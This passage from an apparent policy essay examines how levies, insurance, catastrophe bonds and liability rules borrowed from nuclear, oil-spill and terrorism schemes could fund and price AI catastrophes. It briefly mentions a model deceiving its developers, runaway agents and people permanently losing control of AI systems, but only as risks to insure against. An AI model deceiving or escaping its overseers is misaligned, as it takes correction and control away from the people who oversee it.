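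These objections are serious if the levy is meant to deter, but less serious if it is meant to raise money. The Superfund taxes never closely matched each chemical's danger, yet they paid for cleanups. A government can also avoid unpredictable receipts by fixing the total and dividing it among developers, as the NRC does with its annual fees. Rapid growth would then change each developer's share but not the size of the budget.

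### Pricing without a loss record

The FDIC could test its risk formula against hundreds of failed banks, but AI insurers have no catastrophes to study, and the smaller losses they can study may be misleading. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that most recorded AI incidents involved misinformation, while lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. Even excellent data on copyright claims would be of little use in estimating the chance of a model shutting down a power grid.

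Insurers have responded by offering very little cover. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, specialists in AI risk say the largest developers could face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, but the reinsurer Munich Re limits its policy for AI errors to $50 million. The head of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, said developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". These specialists have an interest in making the danger sound large. But the economics website EconoFact relays a 2025 report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much insurance as it might need.

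Insurers that already bear AI risk often don't charge for it separately. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is in ordinary business policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Some insurers now want to exclude AI claims, which would protect them from unknown losses but could also deprive them of the claims data they need to set a price.

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, thinks the government should make insurers practise on imaginary disasters. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, base the idea on a yearly exercise in the federal terrorism insurance programme. It works like this:

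1. The Treasury describes an attack in detail. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider.
2. Insurers estimate the total loss and work out how much they and the government would each have to pay.
3. A third party combines the answers and passes them to the Treasury without naming the insurers.

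Since 2017, all but the smallest insurers in this market have had to participate, and at least 90 percent respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year running the terrorism programme, so an AI version would be cheap to try.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts have not imagined many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and that people tend to expect only the kinds of disaster they have already seen. Better statistics cannot solve this problem, but writing detailed scenarios would address it. The scenarios could also reveal weaknesses that governments can fix now, even if the cost estimates are poor.

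But the exercise does not estimate how likely the disaster is. A fair yearly premium for a $240 billion disaster is $240 million if the chance is 1 in 1,000, but only $2.4 million if it is 1 in 100,000.

Carpenter and his co-authors concede that an AI disaster could be much larger than a terrorist attack and could set off other disasters. They reply that the losses would still take forms insurers know, whatever caused them. This is persuasive for a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and banks, but less so for a disaster in which people permanently lose control of AI systems, because no insurer has experience of anything similar.

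A yearly exercise may also be too slow. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the next exercise. They recommend basing insurance premiums partly on tests of each system, as cyber insurers do when they hire people to try to break into a customer's network.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes a related plan for catastrophe bonds, in which an independent index would rate each developer's safety and developers with worse ratings would pay investors more. This would reward precautions, unlike a levy on revenue. But there are no past AI catastrophes to show how much a better rating is worth. Testing can also be dangerous, as when the Hugging Face attack began during a test.

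Insurance could even make the data worse. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors if staff had reported a safety problem internally. Directors might take such reports more seriously as a result, but they might also prefer that staff not put them in writing.

### Harm that money cannot repair

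An oil company can pay a fisherman for a season lost to a spill, but no fund can compensate someone who has died, although it can help the family. The vaccine injury fund pays a fixed amount for a death, which settles the claim but doesn't measure what the person lost. If AI killed most of humanity or permanently destroyed democratic government, there might be no courts left to order compensation or insurers to pay it.

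The threat of being billed after a disaster is also a weak deterrent for AI developers. Suppose a government valued each life at $10 million and an AI disaster killed a million people. The loss of life alone would be valued at $10 trillion, about seven times the valuation Anthropic was seeking. No developer could pay damages on that scale, and a pool funded by its rivals would not cover the shortfall.

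A large fee charged before training could still deter a developer from training a dangerous model, even if nobody would be around to collect damages later. But to set the fee, the government would need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and put a value on losses that many people would refuse to price. A rich developer could also just pay it. Governments usually restrict such dangerous activities as well as charging for them. Reactor owners, for example, need a licence however much they are willing to pay for accident cover.

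Insurers might prevent some of these disasters out of self-interest. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an insurer benefits directly when a customer becomes safer after buying a policy, and that car insurers offer safety training and monitor how customers drive. An AI insurer might similarly require better isolation for experimental agents.

That incentive stops at the policy limit. An insurer that has sold $2 billion of cover loses $2 billion whether the disaster does $2 billion of damage or destroys a country. It has no financial reason to pay for extra precautions that only prevent the larger disaster. Its incentive therefore reduces the risk of the larger disaster only if the same precautions work against both. Better isolation probably would, but a method for detecting whether a highly capable model is deceiving its developers might matter mostly in the extreme case.

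### Developers and models out of reach

An American levy could cover foreign developers that want American customers, as New York's charge will. But a foreign company that sells nothing in the United States could still train a model that does damage there.

A levy on revenue would raise little from open models, because their developers publish the parameters and anyone can download and run them without buying anything. Developers also cannot recall the copies if a model proves dangerous. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail the development of open models, presumably because developers would be responsible for what strangers did with them. Yet exempting open models could leave a large gap. Sam Altman expects a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models, though his company, OpenAI, competes with them.

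Liability is also hard to apply across borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta. If the chatbot gives patients false information, the company may be liable at home, but the law does not settle whether Meta is liable too. The article draws ideas from the international nuclear liability conventions, but says that governments competing over AI are unlikely to agree on anything binding soon.

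A national fund could still pay victims of a foreign or open model. The oil spill fund similarly covers spills of oil-sands crude, even though the tax did not apply to that oil. But domestic developers would then pay for damage caused by competitors that contributed nothing. They would have good reason to complain, and some might move part of their work abroad.

### Where the precedents still fit

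The older schemes are most useful for AI disasters that are large enough to bankrupt a developer but small enough to repair. Insurers have had the most success when they can identify the victims and measure the loss, a distinction that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* takes from the political scientist Louis Pauly. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and payment systems for a week could meet both conditions if investigators could trace it.

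Suppose such an attack did $15 billion of damage and the responsible developer could pay only $5 billion. Five rivals could cover the rest by paying $2 billion each. They might struggle to pay if the attack also crashed the industry, but the government could reduce that risk by collecting some of the money beforehand.

Smaller AI companies need such arrangements too. Anthropic's large cash balance makes the judgment-proof problem seem remote for ordinary accidents, but the next company to release a dangerous agent may have far less money. A company can also leave its creditors unpaid without causing a catastrophe. Kahn also reported in October 2026 that the chatbot company Character.ai had filed for bankruptcy.

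The precedents also apply to funding disaster prevention and response. A testing agency needs staff and computers, and its budget does not have to match the damage a model might do. A 1 percent levy on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would raise $1.1 billion a year, more than the NRC's 2026 budget of $971.5 million. A 0.1 percent levy would raise about $108 million, close to what the nuclear industry spends on INPO.

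Part of the money could fund an emergency account, like the Coast Guard's for oil spills, to pay specialists to contain a runaway agent and restore damaged systems before investigators know whose model it was. Safety research is an equally good use, because developers of foreign and open models who never pay the levy can still reduce their models' risks if they choose to use the results.
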